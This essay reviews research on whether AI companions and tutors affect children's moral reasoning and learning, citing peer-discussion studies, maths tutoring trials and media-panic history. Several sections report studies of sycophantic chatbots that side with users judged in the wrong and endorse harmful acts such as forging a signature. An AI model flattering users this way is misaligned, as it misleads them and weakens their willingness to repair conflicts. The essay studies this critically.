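The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended Piaget's theory into adulthood. He gave people dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and scored their reasoning regardless of what they chose. He thought people's reasoning advances when they face conflicts they can't resolve with their current reasoning and have to see things from other people's points of view. Friends provide these experiences, but Kohlberg thought families, schools and workplaces could too. A child with few friends would therefore miss less under his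 theory than under Piaget's.

### Arguing about the other person's reasons

Later researchers tried to find out which part of a moral discussion improves people's reasoning. Kruger (1992), in *The Effect of Peer and Adult-Child Transactive Discussions on Moral Reasoning*, describes a 1983 study in which Berkowitz and Gibbs compared pairs of adults whose moral reasoning advanced after a discussion with pairs whose reasoning did not. The pairs who advanced had engaged in *transactive discussion*, in which each speaker works on the other's reasoning or clarifies her own. Felix would be doing this if he used Noor's objection to improve his own idea, by saying that the timer could wait until she finishes the level, but not if he just repeated that it's his turn.

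Kruger used this idea to test Piaget's claim about peers. She recruited 48 girls with an average age of 8.6 from Girl Scout troops in Atlanta. She randomly assigned half of them to talk with a friend and half to talk with their mothers. Each pair had to discuss two stories about fair sharing until they agreed. Kruger also interviewed each girl alone before and after the discussion and scored her reasoning from 10 to 50, with 10 points between levels.

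The two groups started with similar averages, 32.8 for the girls with friends and 32.0 for the girls with mothers. Afterwards the averages were 35.3 and 32.5. The final gap is a little under a third of a level, or about 0.6 SD.

This supports Piaget only weakly. The result is barely statistically significant, and an experiment with 24 girls in each group would detect a true effect of this size only about half the time. Kruger tested the girls right after a single discussion, so she couldn't tell whether the improvement lasted. Like Piaget, she studied moral judgment and not behaviour, so a girl with a high score might still keep the controller.

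The recordings suggest that friends helped more because girls more often criticised or developed their partner's ideas when talking with a friend. They did this in 12% of their turns with a friend and 3% with their mother. With their mothers, they more often explained their own ideas in answer to a question.

But some mothers and daughters did argue as equals. The more they criticised and built on each other's ideas, the better the daughter tended to reason afterwards (a correlation of 0.60, or 0.44 after allowing for her first score). An adult who lets a child argue back may therefore provide much of what a friend does. What Kruger calls the Socratic style, in which the partner asked questions and the girl explained herself, had almost no relation to later scores. This gives some reason to doubt that an AI tutor can improve children's moral reasoning by questioning them. The finding is tentative,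 because Kruger defined the styles only after seeing her data, and she thinks the Socratic style might work better over a longer period.

From an early age, children challenge their friends' views more often than their mothers'. *Children's reasoning with peers and parents about moral dilemmas* (Mammen, Köymen and Tomasello, 2019) reports a study of 72 German children aged 4 and 6, each paired with a friend or their mother. Each pair heard stories in which one character kept a promise and another broke it to help someone, and then had to divide five gemstones between the two characters. Of the reasons 4-year-olds gave, 48% challenged their partner's view when the partner was a friend and 7% when it was their mother. For 6-year-olds, the figures were 33% and 4%.

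Mammen and colleagues did not test whether the children reasoned better afterwards. In 56% of their discussions with 6-year-olds, mothers suggested a way out of the dilemma, such as helping first and then keeping the promise, but children paired with friends never did.

### Parents, siblings and culture

Piaget probably underestimated how much parents contribute to children's moral development. Walker et al. (2000), in *Parent and peer contexts for children's moral reasoning development*, had 60 older children and teenagers discuss moral conflicts with a parent and with a friend, and followed their development over four years. Both kinds of discussion predicted how fast the children's moral reasoning developed, though in different ways. A child whose AI companion replaced some of her friends might still learn a lot from arguing with her parents.

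Siblings are less equal than friends, since an older brother can often overrule a younger one. But siblings can't easily avoid each other, so they are likely to resume an unsettled quarrel the next day.

Friends are not always equals. A bigger child may keep a game controller for himself, and Mammen and colleagues note that peer relationships might become less equal as children grow up. Quarrels that the stronger child always wins teach the weaker one little about fairness, so an AI companion that spared her such quarrels might do her no harm.

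The theory also favours one idea of fairness. Killen and Smetana point out that researchers who study culture often count duties to family and other people as part of morality, along with justice and avoiding harm. A child who learns to give way to her grandmother may be learning something her community values highly, even if it doesn't raise her score on stories about equal shares. Kruger's participants were all middle-class American girls, and 45 of the 48 were white, so her results may not apply to many of the people who would deliberate in 2080.

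### Telling a chatbot about the quarrel

Suppose Felix goes home before he and Noor have agreed on anything. He tells an agreeable chatbot that Noor wouldn't give him a turn, so he took the controller. The chatbot replies that anyone would have been frustrated and that he deserved to play.

| Part of the quarrel | With Noor | With an agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Neither can command the other | Felix needs her consent to go on playing together | He can end the chat or start a new one |
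| A rival claim | Noor says he agreed to the rule | He hears her side only if he brings it up |
| Giving reasons | He needs a reason she might accept | Almost any reason wins approval |
| Working on the other's reasons | He has to deal with her objection to a timer | He meets no objection |
| Seeing the harm | Noor is visibly upset | The chatbot has only his description |
| Agreeing on a rule | They swap after ten minutes, at the end of a level | He and Noor still have no new rule |

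When Felix complains to the chatbot, he skips nearly every step of working out the quarrel with Noor, but he would also skip most of them if he complained to his grandfather. Complaining to someone else does no damage if he makes up with Noor the next day. The danger is that the chatbot's approval will make him less willing to do so.

A companion could also prevent the quarrel. If Felix plays with a chatbot that lets him have every turn, he has nothing to settle. So agreeable AI might affect children both as an adviser and as a playmate. Cheng and her colleagues provide good experimental evidence about AI as an adviser, but their participants were much older than Felix.

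### What agreeable AI does to adults

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested how often 11 AI models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, affirm users' actions. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. They sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

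On general requests for advice, people approved in 39% of cases and the models' rate was 48% higher. If that means percentage points, as the labels on the paper's chart suggest, the models approved in about 87% of cases; if it means a relative increase, they approved in about 58%.

The Decoder reports an example in which someone asked whether it was okay to hang rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply was that people are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

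Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, people imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had judged to be at fault in a conflict, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The table compares people who got approving replies with people who got disapproving ones.

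| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | up 2.04 points (62%) | down 1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply described as from an AI or a person | 801 | up 1.53 (43%) | down 1.03 (21%) |
| Real past conflict, live chat | 800 | up 1.04 (25%) | down 0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three, but were still substantial for a single conversation. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who got disapproving replies from the AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got approving ones. Approving replies were also less likely to address the other person's point of view, which is missing from Felix's chat.

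Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies as better, trusted the AI behind them more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". Neither a warm tone nor being told that an AI had written the reply significantly changed how right people felt or how much they wanted to repair the conflict. California's rule that companions must remind minors that they are talking to an AI will therefore probably do little to reduce the effects of sycophancy.

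No group in the experiments received a neutral reply, so part of the gap may have arisen because disapproval made people more willing to apologise. The researchers measured intentions straight after one exchange and did not check whether anyone later made up. The participants lived in the United States and had an average age of 38, and the paper gives no separate results for minors.

Most of the participants had grown up without chatbots, and agreeable AI still affected them. Adults who consulted such systems while settling the hard value questions in the early 2030s would run the same risk. The effect on adults is therefore a reason to fix or avoid sycophantic AI whenever people reflect on these questions, whether soon or in 2080. It would be a reason against deferring the questions only if growing up with sycophantic AI did additional and lasting damage.

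### Compared with whom?

In July 2026, the journal *Science* published an exchange about these results. In the letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) accepted that the experiments show a causal effect but questioned their method and interpretation. In *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Simanaitis (2026) quotes Meng's main objection that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people respond in real social life, where they are often sycophantic too. Meng also warned that less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic and so attract fewer users.

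In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues defend comparing AI with strangers who have no stake in the conflict, on the grounds that many people treat AI as a neutral source. They got similar results with paid online workers as the comparison. But they agree that people close to the person asking for advice may respond differently, and leave open whether the gap between AI and humans would then be larger or smaller.

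This open question is important for children because they seldom take their quarrels to a panel of strangers. Felix's best friend might well say that Noor is always like that, and his mother might take his side too. If so, an agreeable chatbot would add to a bias he already meets. But his friend may also want all three of them to play together on Saturday, and his mother may have to face Noor's mother. Unlike a chatbot, they would then have reasons to push him to make up with Noor.

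### From adults to children

The psychologist Anat Perry wrote *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary published with the experiments. According to TechCentral.ie, she believes pushback, criticism and misunderstandings are essential for moral growth. Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations. These predictions are reasonable, but they go beyond the immediate results, because an experiment with a single conversation can't show that anyone lost a skill.

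Agreeable companions would remove the conflicts that teach fairness only if they took children away from other people. At present they don't seem to do this to most users, since few teenagers in Robb and Mann's survey spent more time with companions than with real friends. The time of day also matters. Half an hour with a companion at bedtime probably replaces a book or a video, while half an hour after school could replace time with another child. Cheng and colleagues mention displacement of human relationships as a risk to investigate, but they did not test it.

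Age also matters. Piaget thought the important change happened by about 10, but the companion surveys cover mostly teenagers, who may already have had years of quarrels. Companions may still affect teenagers' moral development, since McDonald et al. (2014) conclude from their study of best friends' discussions that friendship may play an important role in it. The risk would be greatest for small children who get a talking toy before they have any close friends.

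Loneliness complicates the argument because it may lead some children to use AI heavily. A child with no friends has no quarrels with friends for a companion to remove. The companion might make the child less eager to look for friends, or it might give the child enough confidence to approach a classmate. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by surveying children only once.

AI companions don't have to be agreeable. The disapproving chatbot in Cheng's live experiment ran on the same kind of technology as the approving one, and left people more willing to repair a conflict. According to Education Week (2026), the researchers recommend teaching students to ask chatbots to take the other perspective. A companion could do this without being asked, as the Socratic assistant did when Maya wanted to break her promise. It could also suggest that Felix propose a new rule to Noor. He would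 then have to think about her claim, although he might describe it unfairly. He would still need to talk to her to reach an agreement.

A companion could insist on its own turn. Children might take its claim to a turn seriously, since most children in the Robovie experiment objected when an adult stopped the robot's turn in a game. Felix could then practise some of what he does with Noor, but he could also switch the companion off when it annoyed him. The company would have a strong reason to make the companion give way, because the adults in Cheng's experiments preferred the AI that agreed with them.

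### A trial with pairs of friends

A randomised trial could test whether these companions change how children handle real conflicts. Researchers should recruit pairs of friends aged about 8 to 10 who already use companions, so that the trial wouldn't introduce any child to a potentially harmful product. For a school year, some pairs would keep their usual companions, others would get a version that asks for the other person's side of a conflict and encourages the child to make up with them, and the rest would stop using companions. Some children in the last group would probably keep using them anyway, so the researchers would need to track use.

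At the start and end of the year, the researchers would film each pair sharing a game with one controller. People who didn't know which group a pair belonged to would count how often the children engaged with each other's reasons, and note whether they agreed on a rule and whether they kept playing after a quarrel. The researchers would also record how much time the children spent with friends. They would need about 390 pairs per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between two groups, or about 45 per group if the difference were as large as the one Kruger found.

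If children with the usual companions settled their quarrels as well as children without companions, there would be much less reason to fear that companions stop children learning fairness. If they did worse but children with less agreeable companions did not, the problem would be agreeableness, which companies can change. If both groups with companions did worse and saw less of their friends, the problem would be that companions take up time children need with one another, and making the companions less agreeable wouldn't fix that.

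To learn whether any harm lasted, the researchers would have to find the same people at age 30 and ask each to agree on a rule with a stranger who wanted something different.

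## Whether AI tutors that give answers weaken independent reasoning

Far more children use AI for schoolwork than for company, so homework help could affect more of the people who later settle deferred value questions than companions could. The fear is that children who can always get an answer won't learn to work one out. Researchers have tested this in maths and in short reading and writing tasks, with conflicting results.

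### Homework, tests and everyday thinking

Suppose Lina, who is 14, has a homework problem about an €80 jacket whose price a shop raises by 25% and then cuts by 25%. She asks a chatbot for the final price, copies its answer of €75 and gets full marks. In Friday's test the jacket costs €60 and both changes are 20%. Lina writes €60, but the right answer is €57.60. A month later her brother says that a club that lost half its members and then grew by half is back to its original size, and she agrees without checking.

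Lina's homework shows how well she solves problems with the tool, and the test shows how well she does without it. The conversation with her brother shows whether she habitually reasons for herself, which includes noticing that there is something to work out.

The chatbot raises Lina's homework mark at once, because a copied answer gets the same mark as one she understands. But copying lets her skip trying the method, going wrong and finding out why, which is how she would learn it. So her test result can fall while her homework mark rises. The effect on her habit of checking claims is harder to predict. She might forget how percentages work and still check claims, or she might know the method well and never use it outside school. People who take up the deferred questions will need this habit more than any particular method, but most experiments measure test scores.

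### Nearly 1,000 students in Turkey

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment, which compared results with and without an AI tool among nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The students had four 90-minute maths sessions, covering about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students solved practice problems, and then they took an exam without any help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

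The researchers randomly assigned classes to three kinds of practice. Some students had only their textbooks and notes. Others had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and would usually give the answer when asked. The rest had a guided tutor that also ran on GPT-4 but was instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Its instructions also included the correct solution and a teacher-written list of common mistakes.

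| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Answer-giving tutor | 42.1% (48% higher) | 26.7% (17% lower) |
| Guided tutor | 64.5% (127% higher) | 31.7% (no significant change) |

Students who used the answer-giving tutor scored about 0.2 SD lower on the exam. The guided tutor avoided most or all of this loss, but its users learned no more than students with textbooks, even though they scored more than twice as high in practice. The margin of error for the guided tutor's effect on exam scores ranges from a 9% loss to a 7% gain.

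Most students seem to have copied from the answer-giving tutor. When Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. Its arithmetic slips lowered students' practice scores about as much as its faulty methods did, although the slips should have been much easier to catch. If students had studied the faulty methods, they should have repeated them in the exam, but a faulty method in practice did not significantly lower results on the matching exam problem.

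Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Their accuracy would raise practice scores further, but it might not help students in the exam, because they would have even less reason to check an answer before copying it. GPT-4's errors also complicate the comparison between the two tutors, because the guided tutor had the correct solutions as well as instructions to withhold them. We therefore can't tell from the experiment exactly how much effect the withholding had.

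Students who had used the answer-giving tutor didn't think they had learned less, and those with the guided tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. This supports one premise of the argument against deferral, that people may not notice what they lack, although here an ordinary exam was enough to reveal it.

### Two years with a guided tutor

Guided tutors might do more good over a longer period. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested this at 18 Tennessee middle schools from 2024 to 2026. Within each school, they randomly chose which grades would use Khan Academy's practice software with its guided tutor, Khanmigo, in remedial maths sessions. The other grades kept their usual lessons, which in most schools included some practice software without an AI tutor.

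Maths scores rose by about 0.06 SD over a school year, and by about 0.08 SD in the second year. The 0.06 figure falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, although the gains per term meet it. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan emphasises a larger estimate of 0.14 SD for students who took part for the whole second year. That figure is too high if students who left the sessions early kept some of the benefit.

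Khanmigo may have contributed little to these gains. Oreopoulos and Low cite earlier research on Khan Academy without the AI tutor, which found gains of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice on average and 0.0086 SD in classrooms that used the time well. Students in the trial practised for about 11 hours in the second year, so at those rates they would be expected to gain roughly 0.05 to 0.10 SD from practice alone. The trial did not directly compare Khan Academy with and without Khanmigo, so the tutor could still have helped somewhat.

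Most students hardly used Khanmigo. Almost all (96%) sent it at least one message, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Another 39% were bare answers to the tutor's questions, which may show a lack of effort or may just be how children respond to a tutor that keeps asking questions. One student demanded the answer, saying the problem was already wrong and there was no point in doing it again.

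Khan Academy set its AI tutor's chat window to open by itself in January 2026, but students messaged the tutor no more than before. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme whose students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

The Tennessee trial is therefore weak evidence about children who use a guided tutor a lot. Oreopoulos and Low also cite a trial in Ghana of Rori, a WhatsApp-based maths tutor, in which two sessions a week at school raised maths scores by about 0.36 SD. A tutor that guides children through problems can apparently help a good deal if the school makes sure they use it.

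### Word problems and graph problems

Neither school experiment shows how students use ordinary chatbots outside a study. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this use in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but this is much harder with a problem that requires reading a graph and moving its parts on the screen. If AI is changing how students work, the change should therefore appear mainly in word problems after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

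Over the next eleven quarters, the time high school students spent on word problems fell by 31% relative to graph problems. It fell by 27% among college students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change in grade 5. In college placement tests, the gap appeared only when the tests were unsupervised.

Students also seemed to retain less. In supervised placement tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a fall of this size would take a group from 80% correct to 75%. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports a fall from about 80% to 60% correct, but that would cut the odds by more than 60%, not 25%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. As in Turkey, students did better when they could use AI and worse when they couldn't.

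The evidence for a loss of knowledge is weaker than the evidence for a change in study time. It comes from 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Rismanchian and colleagues couldn't observe AI use. Their practice records and placement tests also come from different groups of students, so they can't show that the students who rushed through practice were the ones who later failed. Still, it is hard to think of another cause that would lower supervised results and raise unsupervised ones on the same kind of problem.

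Rismanchian and colleagues call this *cognitive surrender*, other researchers' term for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over a narrow task but keeps control of the reasoning. Lina surrendered the whole problem when she copied €75. She would have offloaded only the arithmetic if she had decided to multiply 80 by 1.25 and then by 0.75 and used a calculator.

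However, the results don't show that students have lost the habit of trying. Under supervision, students spent as long on word problems, relative to graph problems, as they had before ChatGPT. The placement test decides which maths course a student can enter, so they apparently still made an effort when the result mattered and they couldn't use AI.

### Giving up sooner

People may try less hard when nothing depends on the result. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited and paid online. In two of them, participants solved fraction problems, some with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions and would give an answer immediately if they typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants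 could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the comparison was probably unfair, because the researchers had excluded participants who solved too few of the earlier problems, and the assistant helped some weak participants avoid exclusion. The second experiment corrected this by testing everyone before introducing the assistant. The gap in problems solved shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was too small to distinguish from chance.

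A third experiment used reading comprehension questions. People who had lost the assistant answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the others answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%. This is the most relevant of the three results because reading comprehension is closer to moral reasoning than fractions are, though it comes from only 168 people.

How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people who had worked alone. The groups had started out with similar scores, but people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so those who cared less about the task may have been more likely to ask for answers and to give up later.

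Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI might make people give up. Someone who gets answers in seconds may start to feel that several minutes of work is too long, and so ask for help sooner next time. And someone who never struggles through a problem alone may not find out that she can. Either could lead to a lasting habit, but the experiments took about 15 minutes and tested people straight afterwards. Some participants may have given up just because they were annoyed that the assistant had disappeared.

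### An experiment in which AI helped

Unrestricted AI doesn't always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI, mainly ChatGPT (GPT-4o). On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those allowed AI scored 0.27 SD higher than the others, or about 63% against 56% correct. A week later they were still 5.1 percentage points ahead, about three quarters of the original gap.

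A week later, all the students wrote a second essay without AI, and graders also gave higher ratings for style and relevance to those who had been allowed AI the first time. The improvement tended to be larger among students who had used ChatGPT to explain ideas. Those who had used it mainly to write their text produced better essays in the first session but lost this advantage when they had to write alone.

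Each immediate test score is based on only five questions. AI access also led more students to break the rules during that test, although Contractor and Reyes think rule-breaking explains at most a modest share of the gain. The participants were strong students, with an average SAT score of 1386, and those with better grades tended to gain more. If that pattern holds elsewhere, AI could help the best learners more than everyone else.

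### Why the results differ

The table compares the randomised experiments by how well people did without AI afterwards.

| Participants and task | AI | When tested | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish students, grades 9–11, maths | GPT-4, gives answers | Same session | −0.2 SD |
| Turkish students, grades 9–11, maths | GPT-4, guided | Same session | About 0 |
| US students, grades 6–8, maths | Khanmigo, guided | End of school year | +0.06 to +0.08 SD |
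| US adults, fractions (second experiment) | GPT-5, gives answers | Minutes later | −0.2 SD |
| US adults, reading | GPT-5, gives answers | Minutes later | −0.4 SD |
| US undergraduates, new topic | GPT-4o, unrestricted | Same session | +0.27 SD |

The tutor's design explains part of the pattern, since neither guided tutor did measurable harm. The model's age probably explains little. GPT-4 and GPT-5 led to similar losses in maths when they gave answers, and GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-5, led to a gain when students could use it as they liked.

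The type of task may better explain why some studies found learning gains and others found losses. A student practising maths can copy the AI's solutions and skip the practice. The Middlebury students could have ChatGPT write their essays, but they still had to learn enough about gene editing to pass a test, and ChatGPT's explanations helped them learn it. Contractor and Reyes combine their results with those of other randomised experiments and find an average gain of 0.18 SD. They note that the studies that found losses had often let learners hand the exercises over to the AI.

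This explanation is uncertain, though. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines results from many studies, found no significant difference between types of task, or between shorter and longer use. Its estimates were slightly higher for solving problems than for acquiring knowledge, the opposite of what one would expect from the table.

AI can also increase what students learn per hour while reducing how many hours they study, a distinction Contractor and Reyes draw. Their participants spent about the same time learning with and without AI, but used less of it for writing and more for reading and searching. The ALEKS students seem to have used AI mostly to finish sooner. Someone who learns 20% more per hour but studies 30% less will learn 16% less in total (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84). Both findings could therefore be right, and the effect on a whole childhood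 would depend on what children do with the time they save.

Answer-giving tutors could affect younger children either more or less than older ones. The youngest ALEKS students showed no change, but this may be because adults watch them more closely or because they have less access to chatbots. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* argues that primary school children are less able than older ones to judge what a chatbot tells them, but doesn't test this in a trial. None of the experiments in the table included primary school children, so they can't show how the effect differs at that age.

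There is also little evidence on how long these effects last. Only the Middlebury experiment retested people after they had stopped using AI, and it did so after just a week. Oreopoulos and Low could not tell whether the first year's gains lasted through the summer holidays. The losses in Turkey might have faded after a few lessons without AI, or grown as later topics built on what students had failed to learn.

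### From maths to moral reasoning

None of these studies tested moral reasoning, in children or in adults. The closest evidence is an earlier study, described by Rismanchian and colleagues, of 70 undergraduates in a philosophy course. About 20% of the students relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment. More than half of those who clearly used AI denied it, so surveys may overstate how often children try a problem before asking AI. The study shows that students will hand philosophical work to chatbots, but not that they reason worse about right and wrong as a result.

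There is some reason to expect AI tutors that give answers to weaken independent reasoning about moral questions. Suppose Lina has to write an essay on whether a doctor may lie to a patient to spare him distress, and she hands in a chatbot's answer. Later she learns that her friend Ava's band plans to replace Ava, and she wonders whether to tell her. If Lina had written the essay herself, she might have asked who benefits from a comforting lie and what the other person would want to know, and she could have asked the same questions about Ava. Thinking a dilemma through also takes patience, so people who give up sooner on reading questions might settle for the first plausible answer to a moral one.

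But children learn right from wrong more from quarrels, apologies and stories than from writing essays, and Lina can't easily consult a chatbot in the middle of an argument with her brother. Few American children would currently take a personal problem to a chatbot before a person. Copying homework might therefore harm their maths much more than their moral judgment.

If copying did damage moral judgment, the damage would be harder to detect than damage to maths skills. Lina can learn from a maths test that she hasn't understood percentages, but no test will show her that she was wrong about Ava, and she may get an excellent mark for the doctor essay. Students in Turkey misjudged how much they had learned even in maths, where every problem had a correct answer.

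A guided tutor for ethics would also be harder to build. The guided tutor in Turkey worked from teachers' solutions and lists of common mistakes, and nobody can supply these for the question of whether to tell Ava. An ethics tutor could point out that Lina had contradicted herself, but it couldn't check her conclusion against an answer sheet. The hope for Socratic tutors depends on children thinking about the questions, but they might treat this one as many students in Tennessee treated Khanmigo, and reply "because it's mean" until the questions stopped.

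### If the tool is always there

Perhaps unaided reasoning won't matter by 2080, because people will have AI whenever they deliberate. Few people think worse of an engineer for using a calculator, and someone who reasons well with AI but badly without it might still make good decisions.

This reply would be good if people only needed correct answers and AI systems reliably supplied them. But in the long reflection MacAskill describes, people make the moral judgments themselves or hand them over only gradually. They must therefore be able to tell a good argument from a bad one that sounds just as fluent, because a council that approved every argument from its AI advisers would add nothing to their advice. The Turkish students could have caught many of GPT-4's arithmetic errors but mostly didn't.

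The deliberators of 2080 would need to notice when an AI system was wrong, including about questions unlike any they had studied, but they wouldn't need to solve everything alone. An experiment that takes the AI away only indirectly measures whether people can notice its errors.

### A test after years of use

To settle the matter, researchers would have to test people's reasoning on new questions after years of using AI. After the results from Turkey, it would be hard to justify giving children an answer-giving tutor for that long, but many already use general chatbots that way. Researchers could instead randomly assign some schools to build a guided tutor into lessons from about age 10 to 16, and others to carry on as usual. A third group of schools could keep AI out of homework as far as possible, for example by having students do most written work in class.

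The tests should come several months after the programme ends and cover more than the subjects in which students had used AI:

- problems of the kind they had practised, without AI
- unfamiliar moral questions, also without AI, with marks for the reasons they give and not for their conclusions
- an article with a mistake in its argument, and no hint that there is anything to find
- advice from an AI system that is sometimes wrong, to see whether they notice

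The study would need about 1,600 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, and several times as many if researchers assigned whole schools to groups. Children in every group would also use chatbots at home, which would make the groups more alike and any effect harder to find.

If students who had relied on ordinary chatbots did worse only on the problems they should have practised, that would be serious for schools but hardly a reason against deferral. If they also reasoned worse about unfamiliar moral questions and accepted more bad advice, the case against deferral would be much stronger. Researchers should then find out whether a few months of practice without AI closed the gap. If it did, a society could require that practice of anyone who would help settle the deferred questions.

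## What past fears about television, video games and social media show

Nobody will know for decades how growing up with AI affects people's reasoning, but adults have often feared that new media would harm the young. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes a 1941 study of hundreds of children by the American pediatrician Mary Preston, who concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Many parents today would rather their child listened to a radio play than used a phone. People in the 18th century worried about addiction to novels, and in 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for juvenile delinquency.

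### If adults always worry

A sceptic can argue from this history that alarm about AI is almost worthless as evidence of harm. Suppose adults raise the alarm about 95% of harmful media and 90% of harmless ones. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that AI tutors were harmful should raise that estimate only to 21% after hearing the alarm.

A sceptic can also point out that critics expected writing, novels, radio, cinema, comics, television, video games and social media to ruin the young, but civilisation has survived. Some of the generations concerned even seem to have judged better than their parents. Americans who grew up with television, for example, were much less likely than their elders to want a law against interracial marriage. Earlier media didn't stop people from correcting this old moral error, so the sceptic can ask why AI would stop them from correcting others.

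These arguments deserve some weight, but the first only means that alarm about a new medium isn't evidence either way, because people raise it whether or not the medium is harmful. The induction from past media to AI is also weaker than it sounds. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule for such cases, puts the chance that the next item will be the first bad one at 1/(n + 2) after n good ones. Even if AI were just another medium, eight harmless media before it would still leave a 10% chance that it was harmful.

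Some of the eight may also have done harm. A collapse in reasoning would have been obvious, but a loss of 0.2 standard deviations would not, because nobody can compare a generation raised with television to the same generation raised without it.

### Orben's cycle

Orben thinks that the response to each new medium goes through the same four stages:

1. *Panic creation.* The medium takes up more and more of children's free time. People tend to assume that technology drives social change and that they can do little to steer it, so they blame the medium for whatever already worries them about the young.
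2. *Political outsourcing.* Politicians win attention by promising to protect children, but leave scientists to find the solutions. Blaming a medium is also easier than fixing schools or reducing inequality. Wertham's work helped bring about restrictions on comics, but adolescent aggression remained a problem.
3. *Wheel reinvention.* Researchers have no shared theory to carry over from the last medium, so they start by asking whether the new one harms children in general. Only later do they ask which children, what content, and whether troubled children seek the medium out. A researcher named Herzog was already asking in 1941 how the effects of radio depended on age.
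4. *No progress; new panic.* The evidence arrives too late to guide policy. Then another medium becomes popular, people lose interest in the old one, and the research starts again.

Orben criticises this slow research that begins afresh each time, but she doesn't claim that media are harmless. She writes that it is "just a matter of time" before somebody invents a harmful technology, and she wants researchers to be able to spot it quickly. She draws on the writer David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's bad effects are clear, society has adapted to it and can change it only slowly and at great expense. He therefore favoured technologies that are easy to correct, much as people who favour deferral want to avoid irreversible choices.

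She also has doubts about the precautionary principle, which requires companies to prove that a product is safe, as Haidt wants makers of AI companions to do. She calls it extreme and thinks it tends to overlook benefits. Her history supports the sceptics' account of how people react to new media, but it doesn't show how the media affected the children.

### Television before school

Children who watch a lot of television differ in other ways from those who don't, so comparing the two groups can't show what television does. Several economists have instead compared places that a medium reached early with places it reached years later, much as Cantoni and colleagues used the staggered arrival of new textbooks in China.

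In American cities that got television early, both the sixth-graders and the twelfth-graders of 1965 had it before they started school, but in cities that got it late, only the sixth-graders did. If having television before starting school affects test scores, the gap in scores between the two grades should differ between early and late cities, assuming the gap would otherwise have been the same.

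Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, made this comparison using the scores of more than 300,000 American students. The timing of television's arrival was partly accidental, because the US government stopped issuing new station licences from 1948 to 1952 while it sorted out interference between stations. They estimate that each extra year of television before school raised adolescent test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, and they could rule out a loss of more than about 0.03 standard deviations a year.

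This is good evidence against a disaster but weaker evidence against moderate harm. A loss of 0.03 standard deviations a year would add up to 0.15 over five years, a little less than what Turkish students lost by practising with a tutor that gave them answers.

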